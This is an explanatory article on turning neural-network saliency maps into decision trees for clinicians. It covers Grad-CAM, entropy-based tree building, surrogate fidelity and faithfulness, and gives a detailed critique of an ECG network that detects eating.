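# Decision trees built from neural-network saliency maps as explanations for clinicians

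## Saliency maps, decision trees and what agreement between them means

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. The scores make a heat map when laid over an X-ray or a heart recording as colour. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on attributes, which are named, measurable features such as a patient's age or heart rate. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. Some researchers use a network's saliency scores to pick a handful of attributes, then build a small tree from them for clinicians to read.

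The trees are meant to supply detail that a heat map lacks. Suppose a network classifies an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as abnormal, and the heat map is red over one wave. The map shows the cardiologist where to look, but not whether the wave was too tall, too wide, too late, or odd only in combination with its neighbour. A tree containing the test "does this wave last longer than 120 milliseconds?" gives the cardiologist a rule to check or reject.

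*Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two bird photographs with almost identical heat maps, both highlighting the bird. The network classified one bird as an eared grebe and the other as a horned grebe. One answer was wrong, and the maps didn't show why. With a tree, a reader can check the intermediate decisions one at a time and find the wrong one. The medical technicians who worked with Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) on *Cardiac Evidence Backtracking for Eating Behavior Monitoring using Collocative Electrocardiogram Imagining* considered trees the most understandable way to present a classification.

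### From an image to a heat map

Most of these heat maps come from convolutional networks. A convolutional network takes in a grid of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan, and slides filters across it. A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a feature map, which records where that pattern occurs.

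A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so it detects combinations of earlier patterns, and after enough layers these can correspond to something like an ear or a wheel. For a one-dimensional signal, the filters slide along time instead of across a picture. The network then combines what it has computed into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. It learns its filters through training, which adjusts the weights, example after example, until the right class tends to get the highest score.

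Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a common way to get a saliency map out of such a network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply it to the last convolutional layers, whose maps respond to fairly large and meaningful patterns and still keep track of position. Pick a class and call its score y. For each cell (i, j) of each feature map Aₖ, the method computes how fast y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Averaging it over all Z cells of the map gives a single weight for the map:

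αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A large positive αₖ means that more of pattern k would, on average, push the score up. The method then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps hold 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where they hold 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those cells probably belong to another class. When they kept the negative values, the finished maps sometimes spread beyond the object. The finished map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks they used, and software stretches it to cover the picture.

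Sometimes it is enough to know which part of the input a network relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to separate doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90%. Hair is plainly the wrong evidence for a person's job, so the maps alone were enough to reveal the problem. In a heart recording, though, nearly every wave is valid evidence for something, so a clinician also needs to know how the network used it.

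### How a tree chooses its tests

Programs usually grow a tree from the top down, one test at a time. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, describes a program called ID3 that picks each test by entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group has the disease, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when everybody in the group has the same diagnosis and 1 when the group splits evenly.

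In an invented example, four of ten patients with chest pain have had a heart attack, so p = 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The two candidate tests are whether the patient is over 60 and whether the patient has a raised blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

| Test | Answer | Patients | Heart attacks | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin raised? | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.81 |
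| Troponin raised? | No | 6 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Over 60? | Yes | 5 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Over 60? | No | 5 | 1 | 0.72 |

The program weights each group's entropy by its share of the patients. For troponin that gives 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.71 bits, so the test has removed 0.97 − 0.71 = 0.26 bits of uncertainty. The same calculation for age gives a gain of only 0.12 bits. The program therefore puts troponin at the root and repeats the process within each of the two new groups. For a continuous attribute, such as heart rate, later programs try different thresholds and treat each as a candidate test.

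Without a limit, the splitting continues until every group is pure or no useful tests remain. A tree's height is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf. With yes-or-no tests, the maximum number of leaves doubles with each added level, from 8 at height 3 to 1,024 at height 10. Each split also leaves fewer cases per group, so our ten patients would be in groups of one or two by the third test. Quinlan advised preferring the simpler of two trees that fit the training cases equally well, since it is more likely to have captured a real pattern.

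Picking the best test at each step does not guarantee the best tree overall. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite several studies in which optimising the whole tree at once added a few percentage points of accuracy on new cases. A poor result from a small tree may therefore be partly due to the procedure that grew it.

A forest instead gets its accuracy by combining the outputs of many trees. In the version that Breiman (2001) made standard in *Random Forests*, each tree learns from a random resample of the cases and considers only a small random group of attributes at each test, and the trees then vote. On a diabetes data set the forest's error was 24.2%, against an average of 33.1% for its individual trees, and on a liver data set it was 25.1% against 40.6%. These gaps somewhat overstate the forest's advantage, because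 the single trees were its own deliberately randomised members, and a carefully grown tree would probably do better. The forest's advantage is still real, but the result is much harder to read. Breiman combined 100 unpruned trees in most of these experiments, and called the result a "black box" that itself needed explaining.

### Learning from diagnoses or from the network

Entropy can be calculated whether or not the labels are true. Suppose a network that takes only the ECGs of the ten patients flags five of them: all four with raised troponin, and the one heart attack that the troponin test missed. It is right about nine of the ten patients. If we replace the real diagnoses with the network's outputs and grow the tree again, the starting entropy is 1 bit and the raised-troponin group becomes pure. The information gain from the troponin test rises from 0.26 bits to 0.61.

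A tree trained on diagnoses is a model of heart attacks and an alternative to the network, whereas a tree trained on the network's outputs for the same patients and attributes is a model of the network. A surrogate tree is offered as a stand-in for another model, and ideally it learns from that model's outputs. Vidal and Ferry write the aim as minimising L(g, h) + λR(g), where h is the original model, g the surrogate, L the mismatch between their outputs, and R a penalty on the surrogate's complexity. The number λ sets how much mismatch one will accept for a simpler tree.

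*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. TREPAN generates additional cases, drawing each attribute's value from the range seen in the data, and has the network label them, so that it chooses each test using at least 1,000 cases. On heart-disease data from 303 patients, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the tree that learned from the network 81.8%, and a conventional tree that learned from the true diagnoses 71.0%. TREPAN's tree also used fewer tests, about 12 on average against 17.5, though each took more reading because it could have the form "at least two of these three conditions". Learning from the network probably worked better in this experiment in part because TREPAN could generate more labelled cases whenever it needed them.

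### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Craven and Shavlik also distinguished accuracy from fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's output matches the true label, and fidelity is the share in which the surrogate's output matches that of the model it explains. If the chest-pain tree is reduced to its first test, it outputs "heart attack" when troponin is raised and "no heart attack" otherwise. This smaller tree is right about eight of the ten patients and agrees with the network about nine, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 90%.

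A surrogate's agreement with the network does not imply that it predicts the data accurately, or vice versa. On one of Craven and Shavlik's genetic data sets, the tree matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%). In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and found that some surrogates copied most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made it worth using, and so predicted the data worse than a simple linear model fitted directly to the data.

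Fidelity can also look high because one class is rare. If a network flags 5 patients in 100, a tree that flags nobody agrees with it 95% of the time. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each class. In this example, the tree's fidelity would be 100% for patients the network did not flag and 0% for those it did.

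In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They argue that this should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. The chest-pain tree is plausible, because any doctor would accept troponin as a reason, and its fidelity is 90%. But it is unfaithful, because the network was given only the ECGs and no troponin values. The tree's fidelity is high because troponin and some feature of the ECG happened to rise together in these patients.

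Real cases are seldom so clear-cut, because the tree's attributes usually come from the network's input. If two neighbouring waves lengthen together and the network depends on one of them, a tree that tests the other will agree with the network almost everywhere. Vidal and Ferry call a surrogate "faithful" if it matches the original model on every input in the domain of interest. Even with this complete fidelity, the two models may reach the same answers in different ways. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that, in experiments on language models, two models with matching predictions did not necessarily give weight to the same parts of the input.

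Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with a network's reasoning, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the network's score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most were also the ones Grad-CAM scored highly. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the older methods they tried did worse. Other tests make different assumptions and can give different results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any explanation method.

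### What to ask of a tree built from a saliency map

A decision tree can include only the attributes its builders supply, so it matters how they chose them. They might have used the saliency scores, another importance score or a specialist's list. If they used the saliency scores, it also matters whether anyone built a comparison tree with attributes chosen another way.

Limiting the number of attributes or the height of the tree keeps it readable, but either limit may reduce accuracy or fidelity. A score for a forest, or for a tree of height 12, is weak evidence of how well the small tree shown to a clinician would perform.

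The common claim that a tree performs about as well as the network it explains compares their accuracies, not their predictions for individual patients. Two models that are each correct for 80% of patients can disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different patients.

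## An ECG network that detects eating: from heat map to ranked heartbeat features

A meal changes the heartbeat slightly. In one drug-safety trial, *Confirmation of the cardiac safety of nolasiban in a randomised cohort*, volunteers' heart rates rose by up to 10 beats a minute after eating, and their corrected QT interval shortened by 10 milliseconds. The QT interval is the time the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, take to activate and recover electrically, and the corrected value adjusts for heart rate. In another trial, *Evaluation of clinical cardiac safety of zilurgisertib*, a high-fat breakfast changed the corrected interval by 11.7 milliseconds two hours after dosing and 8.6 milliseconds at four hours.

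Zhang and colleagues trained a network to detect eating from the ECG, so that a wearable recorder could log meals without relying on the wearer's memory. The work dates back to at least 2022, when an earlier version, *Cardiac Evidence Mining for Eating Monitoring using Collocative Electrocardiogram Imagining*, appeared.

The data consisted of 150,037 ten-second samples from West China Hospital of Sichuan University, about 17 days of recording in total. Technicians labelled 85,508 samples as eating or digesting and 64,529 as non-eating, so a program that always answered "eating" would be right 57% of the time. In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained the network on 90% of the samples and tested it on the other 10%. They split the data at random by sample, not by person, so samples from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The network may therefore be less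 accurate on people whose recordings weren't in the training data.

### A heartbeat as a grid of comparisons

A normal heartbeat on an ECG begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows as the ventricles activate, and then a broader bump, the T wave, as they recover. The line then stays nearly flat until the next P wave. Cardiologists mostly read this trace by comparing the timing and shape of its waves. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network whose heat map would show such comparisons too, so they built them into the input.

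They cut each signal into n short segments and filled an n × n grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds how much segment i differs from segment j. The diagonal would normally hold only zeros, because no segment differs from itself, so they used it to store a feature of each individual segment.

Suppose a simple signal has the heights 0, 5, 0, 5, with a "beat" every two segments. The differences in the first row are 0, 5, 0, 5, those in the second are 5, 0, 5, 0, and the rows keep alternating. The zeros form diagonal stripes two cells apart. In a real ECG grid, a pattern that recurs with each heartbeat also forms parallel diagonal stripes. The distance between the stripes gives the time between beats, and the length of a stripe gives the duration of the pattern.

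Zhang and colleagues filled the grid in seven ways, using four measures of distance or similarity between two segments, and the maximum, average or minimum of the two. Used alone, the seven grids gave accuracies from 70.38% to 72.84%, and three did worse than the base model, a standard 18-layer network called ResNet18 that took the raw signal. Stacking all seven grids, like the colour channels of a photograph, raised accuracy to 73.57%.

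### The striped template

A convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring cells, so it can easily detect a piece of a stripe but not the distance to the next one. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a template of diagonal stripes to each block of the network. If Fₖ is a feature map and Ω the template, the network replaces Fₖ with

Fₖ* = Fₖ ⊙ Ω + Fₖ

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. Each cell of the feature map is thus multiplied by 1 + Ω. The template itself is a cosine wave running across the diagonals of an m × m map:

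Ω(i, j) = a cos(2πT|i − j|/m + b) + c

Ω depends only on |i − j|, the time separating the two segments, so it is constant along any diagonal. The network learns a, b, c and T separately for each block. A larger T puts the diagonal stripes closer together. In an 8 × 8 map with T = 2, b = 0 and a = c = 0.5, Ω is 1 on the main diagonal, so the network doubles those cells. Two steps away, Ω is 0 and the cells keep their value. Four steps away, Ω is 1 again.

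| Network | Accuracy | Eating samples classified correctly | Non-eating samples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on the raw signal | 71.85% | 77.71% | 64.47% |
| Comparison grids, no template | 73.57% | 83.26% | 61.39% |
| Comparison grids with template | 74.38% | 80.92% | 66.13% |

The template added 0.81 percentage points of accuracy, and the whole redesign added 2.53. Without the template, the comparison grids helped the network on eating samples but made it worse on non-eating ones, while the version with the template beat the base model on both. Zhang and colleagues also tested older and more specialised methods, and the best of these, a network using the signal's frequency spectrum, reached 73.45%. They give no range over the ten rounds for any of these figures, so it is hard to tell how reliable a gap of under one point is.

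Their main aim was to give a readable account of the network's evidence, and they treat the gain in accuracy as a by-product. But even the best network was wrong on about a quarter of the samples, and Grad-CAM produces a map whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

### Decoding the map into waves

Grad-CAM can produce a map at any convolutional layer, and the usual practice is to use a late one. Zhang and colleagues instead made a map for each layer or block of the network and averaged them with equal weight. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to different layers of two image networks, the maps became less accurate at locating the object as the layers got shallower. Including shallow layers may likewise have made the averaged ECG map less precise, but the two tasks are quite different, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their average with a map from the last layer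 alone.

The averaged map, S, is stretched to the size of the input grid. Each cell S(i, j) then scores the comparison between segments i and j. A technician thinks in waves, which are longer than these segments, so two further equations convert the scores. Equation 9 in the paper gives a score to each single wave:

s = (1/n) Mᵀ (S1 + Sᵀ1) / (2‖1‖)

**1** is a column of n ones, so S**1** adds up each row of the map and Sᵀ**1** adds up each column. The membership table M has a 1 where a segment belongs to a wave and a 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by Mᵀ adds up the totals of all the segments in each wave. Each cell of the map therefore contributes half its score to the wave of each of the two segments it compares.

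Equation 10 keeps the comparisons. The score for waves p and q is the sum of all cells that compare a segment of p with a segment of q:

W(p, q) = Σ S(i, j), over every i in p and every j in q

An invented map of four segments shows both calculations. It has a short wave A, which consists of segment 1, and a long wave B, which consists of segments 2, 3 and 4.

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
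|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Segment 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Segment 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Segment 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The rows add up to 16, 13, 9 and 8, and the columns to 18, 11, 9 and 8. Averaging the row and column totals gives the segments 17, 12, 9 and 8. Wave A therefore gets 17, and wave B gets 12 + 9 + 8 = 29. Equation 9 also divides both results by n‖1‖, which is 4 × 2 = 8 here, but this doesn't affect their order, so B ranks first.

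The pair A with A uses only the top left cell and scores 9. A with B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and B with A scores 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. The nine cells that compare B with itself add up to 21, so this pair ranks first.

### Fifteen sections, 120 pairs

For the actual ranking, Zhang and colleagues divided the heartbeat into 15 sections, which are finer than the usual waves. The section they call ST runs from the lowest point of the S wave to the peak of the T wave. Cardiologists normally use "ST segment" for a shorter stretch that ends where the T wave begins. PQ runs from the peak of the P wave to the lowest point of the Q wave. Zhang and colleagues chose these boundaries because a program can find them automatically.

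Fifteen sections give 105 pairs of different sections (15 × 14 / 2) and 15 pairs that compare a section with itself, such as the ST of one heartbeat with the ST of another, for a total of 120. But Equation 10 gives 15 × 15 = 225 scores, because it scores A with B separately from B with A. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they merged the two scores. In the toy map, adding them gives the mixed pair 16, which ranks it above A with A at 9, while averaging them gives 8, which ranks it below.

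A ten-second sample contains several heartbeats, so it has several copies of each section. The researchers summarised these copies by their mean and standard deviation to get attributes that a tree can test. Their medical technicians considered these the most straightforward statistics. If the tree builder receives both statistics for every candidate, it has 30 numbers for the single sections and 240 for the pairs. The text does not define which quantity is averaged, whether voltage, duration or something else. A clinician would need to know this before checking a rule such as "mean ST above 0.3".

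The saliency scores then rank the candidates. Among single sections, TP (the stretch between the T wave and the next P wave) ranks first, followed by ST, the rising part of the P wave, and PQ. Among pairs, the top three are ST–TP, TP–TP and ST–ST. The first 21 pairs all contain TP or ST, and all 40 pairs that Zhang and colleagues list contain at least one of the top four single sections. The pair ranking therefore seems largely to repeat the single-section ranking, with few signs that comparing two sections matters when neither section matters alone.

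Zhang and colleagues consider the ranking consistent with medical research that found eating mainly affects the QT interval. This finding fits ST, which lies inside that interval, but TP lies outside it because it starts after the T wave ends.

### Longer sections can collect more score

The equations offer another possible reason for TP's first place. Equation 9 adds up the scores of all the segments in a section without dividing by how many there are, and Equation 10 does the same for the cells of a pair. This is a reading of the formulas, and Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it. In the toy map, wave B came first even though its three segments averaged 9.7 against 17 for A's single segment. The pairs change even more:

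| Pair | Sum | Cells | Average per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with B | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |
| A with B, both directions | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| A with A | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |

Dividing by the number of cells reverses the order completely.

Published measurements give a rough idea of how unequal the real sections are. *Heart Rate Correction of the J-to-Tpeak Interval* (Hnatkova, Vicente and colleagues, 2019) measured 523 healthy adults and found that, at 60 beats a minute, the QT interval lasted about 419 milliseconds in women and 399 in men. The time from the end of the QRS complex to the peak of the T wave, which makes up most of the eating study's ST section, was 232 milliseconds in women and 201 in men. The P wave starts about 162 milliseconds before the QRS complex, according to *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs* (Egharevba, Uche and colleagues,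 2026). A beat at this rate lasts 1,000 milliseconds, which leaves about 430 for TP. The other lengths below follow from the same two sets of measurements, assuming that the P wave peaks halfway through.

| Section | Place in the ranking | Approximate length at 60 beats a minute |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 1 | 430 ms |
| ST | 2 | 200–230 ms, plus a short stretch after the S wave's lowest point |
| Start to peak of the P wave | 3 | 57 ms |
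| PQ | 4 | 105 ms |
| R, S and Q | 6, 7 and 9 | 91 ms for the whole QRS complex |
| Peak to end of the T wave | 10 | 100 ms |

The two longest sections, TP and ST, also rank highest. They are still the longest at 77 beats a minute, roughly the average rate that Egharevba and colleagues recorded, although TP shortens to about 240 milliseconds. A map with the same score in every cell would also rank TP first and ST second. At 60 beats a minute, about 87% of that map's total score would fall in pairs that include TP, ST or both.

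Length can't fully explain the ranking. The falling part of the T wave is longer than the whole QRS complex, yet it ranks below R, S and Q. The rising part of the P wave is short but ranks third. Some parts of the beat were evidently highlighted more strongly than others on the map, but the published ranking doesn't separate this difference from the effect of length.

There is also a good physiological reason for TP to matter. When the heart speeds up from 60 to 70 beats a minute, each beat becomes 143 milliseconds shorter. The slopes that Hnatkova and colleagues measured imply that the QT interval shortens by only about 20 of those milliseconds. If the P wave and the gap after it hardly change, TP has to shorten by the remaining 120 or so, more than a quarter of its length. TP would therefore be good evidence for a network that detects eating through a faster heartbeat. But the example maps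 cast some doubt on TP's lead. Zhang and colleagues report that in these maps the network with the template focused on the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex) for non-eating signals and on ST for eating signals. They do not mention TP. A long section with middling scores would produce this mismatch, though a few examples aren't enough to be sure.

Other ECG researchers have also adjusted for length. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, divided each section's score by its length before ranking. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, recorded 54 people during seven activities, such as sitting and running, and split the time from one R peak to the next into four equal bins. The two middle bins scored highest almost throughout, and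 length cannot be the reason because all four bins were equally long. However, equal bins match the waves only roughly. Getnet and colleagues associate the third bin with the P wave, but at 60 beats a minute the P wave begins about 800 milliseconds after the R peak, which is in the fourth bin.

A third option is to subtract what chance would give. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, measured how much of a map's score fell in the part of the beat that medical guidelines single out for a given disease. Random maps already placed 38.1% there for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and 31.9% for two other conditions. The researchers therefore calculated

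(share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one. One method placed 47.7% of its score in the ischaemia region, which sounds respectable, but the corrected value is only 15.5%. By the same reasoning, TP would need well over 43% of the total score at 60 beats a minute before its share meant anything. Zhang and colleagues could apply any of these corrections to their existing maps without retraining the network.

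### How much of the pattern comes from the template

With the template, the heat maps had clearer and more regular diagonal stripes than without it. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the template works. Some of this regularity follows directly from the arithmetic, however. They apply Grad-CAM to Fₖ*, the feature maps after multiplication, and the same template multiplies every feature map in a block. It can therefore be moved outside the sum, and also outside the ReLU step, because 1 + Ω is never negative:

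ReLU(Σₖ αₖFₖ*) = (1 + Ω) ⊙ ReLU(Σₖ αₖFₖ)

Here αₖ is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map k. Zhang and colleagues define Ω to lie between 0 and 1, so the template can give one cell up to twice the score of another with the same underlying evidence. Stripes would appear even if the rest of the map were flat. This derivation is again a reading of the published formulas, and it applies to each layer's map before averaging.

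These stripes are not necessarily misleading, because the network does calculate with the multiplied values, and a map that left out the template would misrepresent it. But they are poor evidence that the network learned the heart's rhythm by itself. The strength of the effect is also unknown, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the trained values of a, b, c and T.

The template probably affects the ranking of pairs more than that of single sections. Every row of Ω crosses several bright and dark stripes, so the row totals are roughly equal and no section gains much over the others, but individual cells still differ. If the stripes are one heartbeat apart and the main diagonal is bright, comparisons of a section with itself in other beats get the largest boost. TP–TP and ST–ST do rank second and third among the pairs. But the only other pair of this kind in the top 40 is the rising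 part of the P wave with itself, in 34th place, so the boost cannot have been overwhelming. The template also seems to contribute little to ST's high rank, since the network without it focused on ST in the example maps too.

The template T is the same for every sample after training, so its fixed spacing also fits some heart rates better than others. Stripes spaced for 60 beats a minute are half a beat out of step with a heart at 70 beats a minute after about three seconds. Because heart rate rises after a meal, the quality of the match could help the network to recognise eating. The network could then be detecting little more than a faster pulse, even though its map highlighted particular pairs of waves. Zhang and colleagues report that heart rate and its variability alone gave only moderate performance in their initial study, which is some evidence against this. However, they did not test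 whether the finished network still works on samples matched for heart rate.

### One ranking from many maps

Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each sample, but Zhang and colleagues publish a single ranking for the whole data set. They do not explain how they turned the maps into that ranking. Equation 8 averages over the layers of the network, and Equations 9 and 10 add up scores within one map, so none of the three combines samples.

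The choice could change the ranking. If the example maps are typical, ST would rank higher using eating samples alone, and the PR interval would rank higher using non-eating samples. A plain average over all samples would give eating more weight, because it accounts for 57% of them. Grad-CAM scores also have no fixed scale, so a few samples with very large values could dominate an average unless each map is rescaled first. The ranking could also include or exclude the quarter of samples that the network misclassified.

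The other ECG studies specify which samples they used. Wagner and colleagues used the 100 samples per diagnosis that the network scored highest, because these should show most clearly what it had learned. Gumpfer and colleagues used only patients with the disease whom the network had correctly identified. Getnet and colleagues used only correctly classified recordings and reported results separately for each activity. Each choice leaves out the network's mistakes, so the resulting scores describe the network only when it performs well.

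A tree meant to explain the eating network would also have to reproduce the network's mistakes, and attributes chosen only from its correct predictions might not be the right ones for that. If the pooled maps included samples that Zhang and colleagues later used to test their trees, the attribute choice would also have drawn on the test data, and the trees' scores could be slightly too high.

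## The ECG trees: attribute limit, height limit and what was tested

Zhang and colleagues had 15 single sections and 120 pairs in ranked order, far more than a technician could follow in one tree. They therefore limit both the number of ranked attributes a tree may use and its height. Equation 11 in their paper states the choice as a search:

{aₜ}* = arg max ρ(Tr({aₜ}, h)), where 1 ≤ t ≤ t_max and 1 ≤ h ≤ h_max

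The set {aₜ} contains the first t attributes in the ranking. The tree builder, Tr, takes those attributes and a height h and returns a tree (or a forest). The score ρ is either accuracy or F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. "Arg max" means the choice with the highest score, and the star marks the set of attributes chosen this way. Whoever wants the tree sets the two limits, t_max and h_max.

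So the program builds a tree from the top attribute alone, another from the top two, another from the top three, and so on up to t_max. It does this for every height up to h_max and keeps the tree with the best score. Here is an invented example with t_max = 3 and h_max = 2:

| Attributes supplied | Accuracy at height 1 | Accuracy at height 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ST–TP | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| ST–TP, TP–TP | 60.1% | 63.4% |
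| ST–TP, TP–TP, ST–ST | 61.5% | 63.2% |

The search picks the tree of height 2 with two attributes. With a height limit of 1, it would pick all three attributes. Adding ST–ST lowers the score at height 2, even though the builder doesn't have to use it. ST–ST makes the best single test, so the builder puts it at the root, but the resulting tree is slightly worse than the one that starts with another pair.

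The ranking makes the search feasible. There are 2¹²⁰ subsets of 120 pairs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, and over 10³² of them contain 40 pairs or fewer. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the list grows. With the ranking, there are only 40 sets to try, one for each t from 1 to 40. Trying 20 heights for each set gives 800 trees.

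Ranking errors matter most when they push a useful pair below the attribute limit, because a pair ranked 41st can never enter the tree. A useless pair near the top does less harm, since the builder can usually leave it out.

The equation also has no penalty for tree size, unlike Vidal and Ferry's formula for surrogates. If a tree of height 20 scores a tenth of a point higher than one of height 6, the search returns the tree of height 20. Only the limits on attributes and height keep the tree readable, and Zhang and colleagues do not recommend values for them.

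### Five rankings and 800 settings

The experiment compared five rankings. Three ordered the single sections, using saliency maps from the base model, the network with comparison grids, and the network with both the grids and the striped template. The other two ordered the pairs, using maps from the two grid networks. The base model has no pair ranking because it takes the raw signal as input, so its map scores moments in time rather than comparisons.

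For each ranking, Zhang and colleagues built ordinary entropy trees and forests. They built the forests with LightGBM, a program that adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. The researchers wanted both single trees and forests because a single tree depends heavily on how well each attribute separates the classes by itself, while a forest can make better use of weak attributes in combination.

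The height limit ranged from 1 to 20 and the attribute limit from 1 to 40, and the paper reports 800 runs in total. One ranking and one builder would account for all 800 (20 × 40). Five rankings and two builders would make 8,000 combinations, so the reported figure probably counts only the settings of the two limits.

The published curves cover heights 6, 8, 10, 16, 18 and 20. Single trees scored between 63% and 68% and forests between 67% and 72%, against 74.38% for the best network. Always answering "eating" would score 57%, so the best single trees achieved only about 63% of the network's improvement over that answer. Two older classifiers in the same study, both support vector machines, reached 68.98% and 71.01% without saliency maps. The single trees scored below both, and the best forests were only about one percentage point above the better one.

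Pairs of sections gave better results than single sections with both builders, and the pair ranking from the network with the template did best overall. Its lead over the other pair ranking was clearest in trees of heights 6, 8 and 10. At heights 16 to 20, it led with up to about 13 attributes, but with more attributes the two rankings gave similar accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the template moving the effective attributes nearer the top of the ranking. A taller tree with more attributes can make up for a worse ranking by combining weaker ones. This explanation is plausible and favours the method, because a clinician would want a tree with few attributes and few tests. However, the curves would also meet if the first 13 places in the two rankings held mostly the same pairs. The researchers published only one of the rankings, so nobody else can check this.

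Among the single sections, the rankings differed visibly only between about 5 and 12 attributes. This is partly because there are only 15 sections, so any two rankings share at least nine of their top 12, and their top 15 are identical.

The advantage of pairs over single sections is harder to interpret. It appears even when both rankings come from the same network, so a better network can't be the whole explanation. But the pair trees may have had more statistics to choose from, which could account for some of the gain whatever the value of comparing waves. The printed example of a single-section tree uses two statistics, the mean and the standard deviation, while the pair example uses five, labelled min, max, mean, std and dist. If the tree builder received every statistic for each attribute, 40 pairs would supply 200 numbers and all 15 sections only 30.

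Zhang and colleagues describe a training set and a test set for each round, but no third set for choosing t and h. If they picked the tree that scored best on the test samples from among many, its score would be slightly too high. The effect is probably small because each test set has about 15,000 samples. If the samples are independent, chance would typically move an accuracy near 67% by only 0.4 percentage points.

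A larger problem is that few of the trees plotted in the curves are readable. A tree of height 6 can have up to 64 leaves, and one of height 20 can have over a million, far more than the roughly 135,000 training samples. The researchers also tested shorter trees but did not publish curves for them.

### A printed tree with fifteen tests

The two example trees that Zhang and colleagues print are much smaller, each with 15 tests on four levels. In the single-section tree, eight tests use ST, five use PQ and two use the P wave. Each box contains a test and the share of all samples that reach it.

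The root tests whether the mean of ST is below 15.9, and 65.4% of samples pass. A sample with a mean of 50 is among the 34.6% that fail, and the next test is whether the mean of ST is below 36.29. It fails again, along with 7.5% of samples, which are then tested on whether the standard deviation of PQ is below 30.14. Whether the sample passes or fails, the last test is on either the mean or the standard deviation of ST.

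A technician can easily follow this path but would struggle to say what it means medically. The boxes have no units to show which quantity the mean summarises. ST lasts 200 milliseconds or more at a resting heart rate, so a mean below 15.9 in most samples cannot be its duration in milliseconds. Some samples also combine a mean below 15.9 with a standard deviation above 59.98, which fits a quantity that can be positive or negative. The tests therefore probably concern the height of the trace in the recorder's own units. If so, the thresholds might not work on another recorder, or even on the same one with its electrodes in a different place.

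The pair tree is even harder to put into words. Its root tests whether "diff_min(T,ST)" is below 0.89. A cardiologist would need to know how the program measures the difference between T and ST before agreeing or disagreeing with that test.

Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for either printed tree. Both trees have four levels, and the published scores start at height 6, so the scores do not show how well a technician would do by following either tree.

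### Accuracy does not fix agreement

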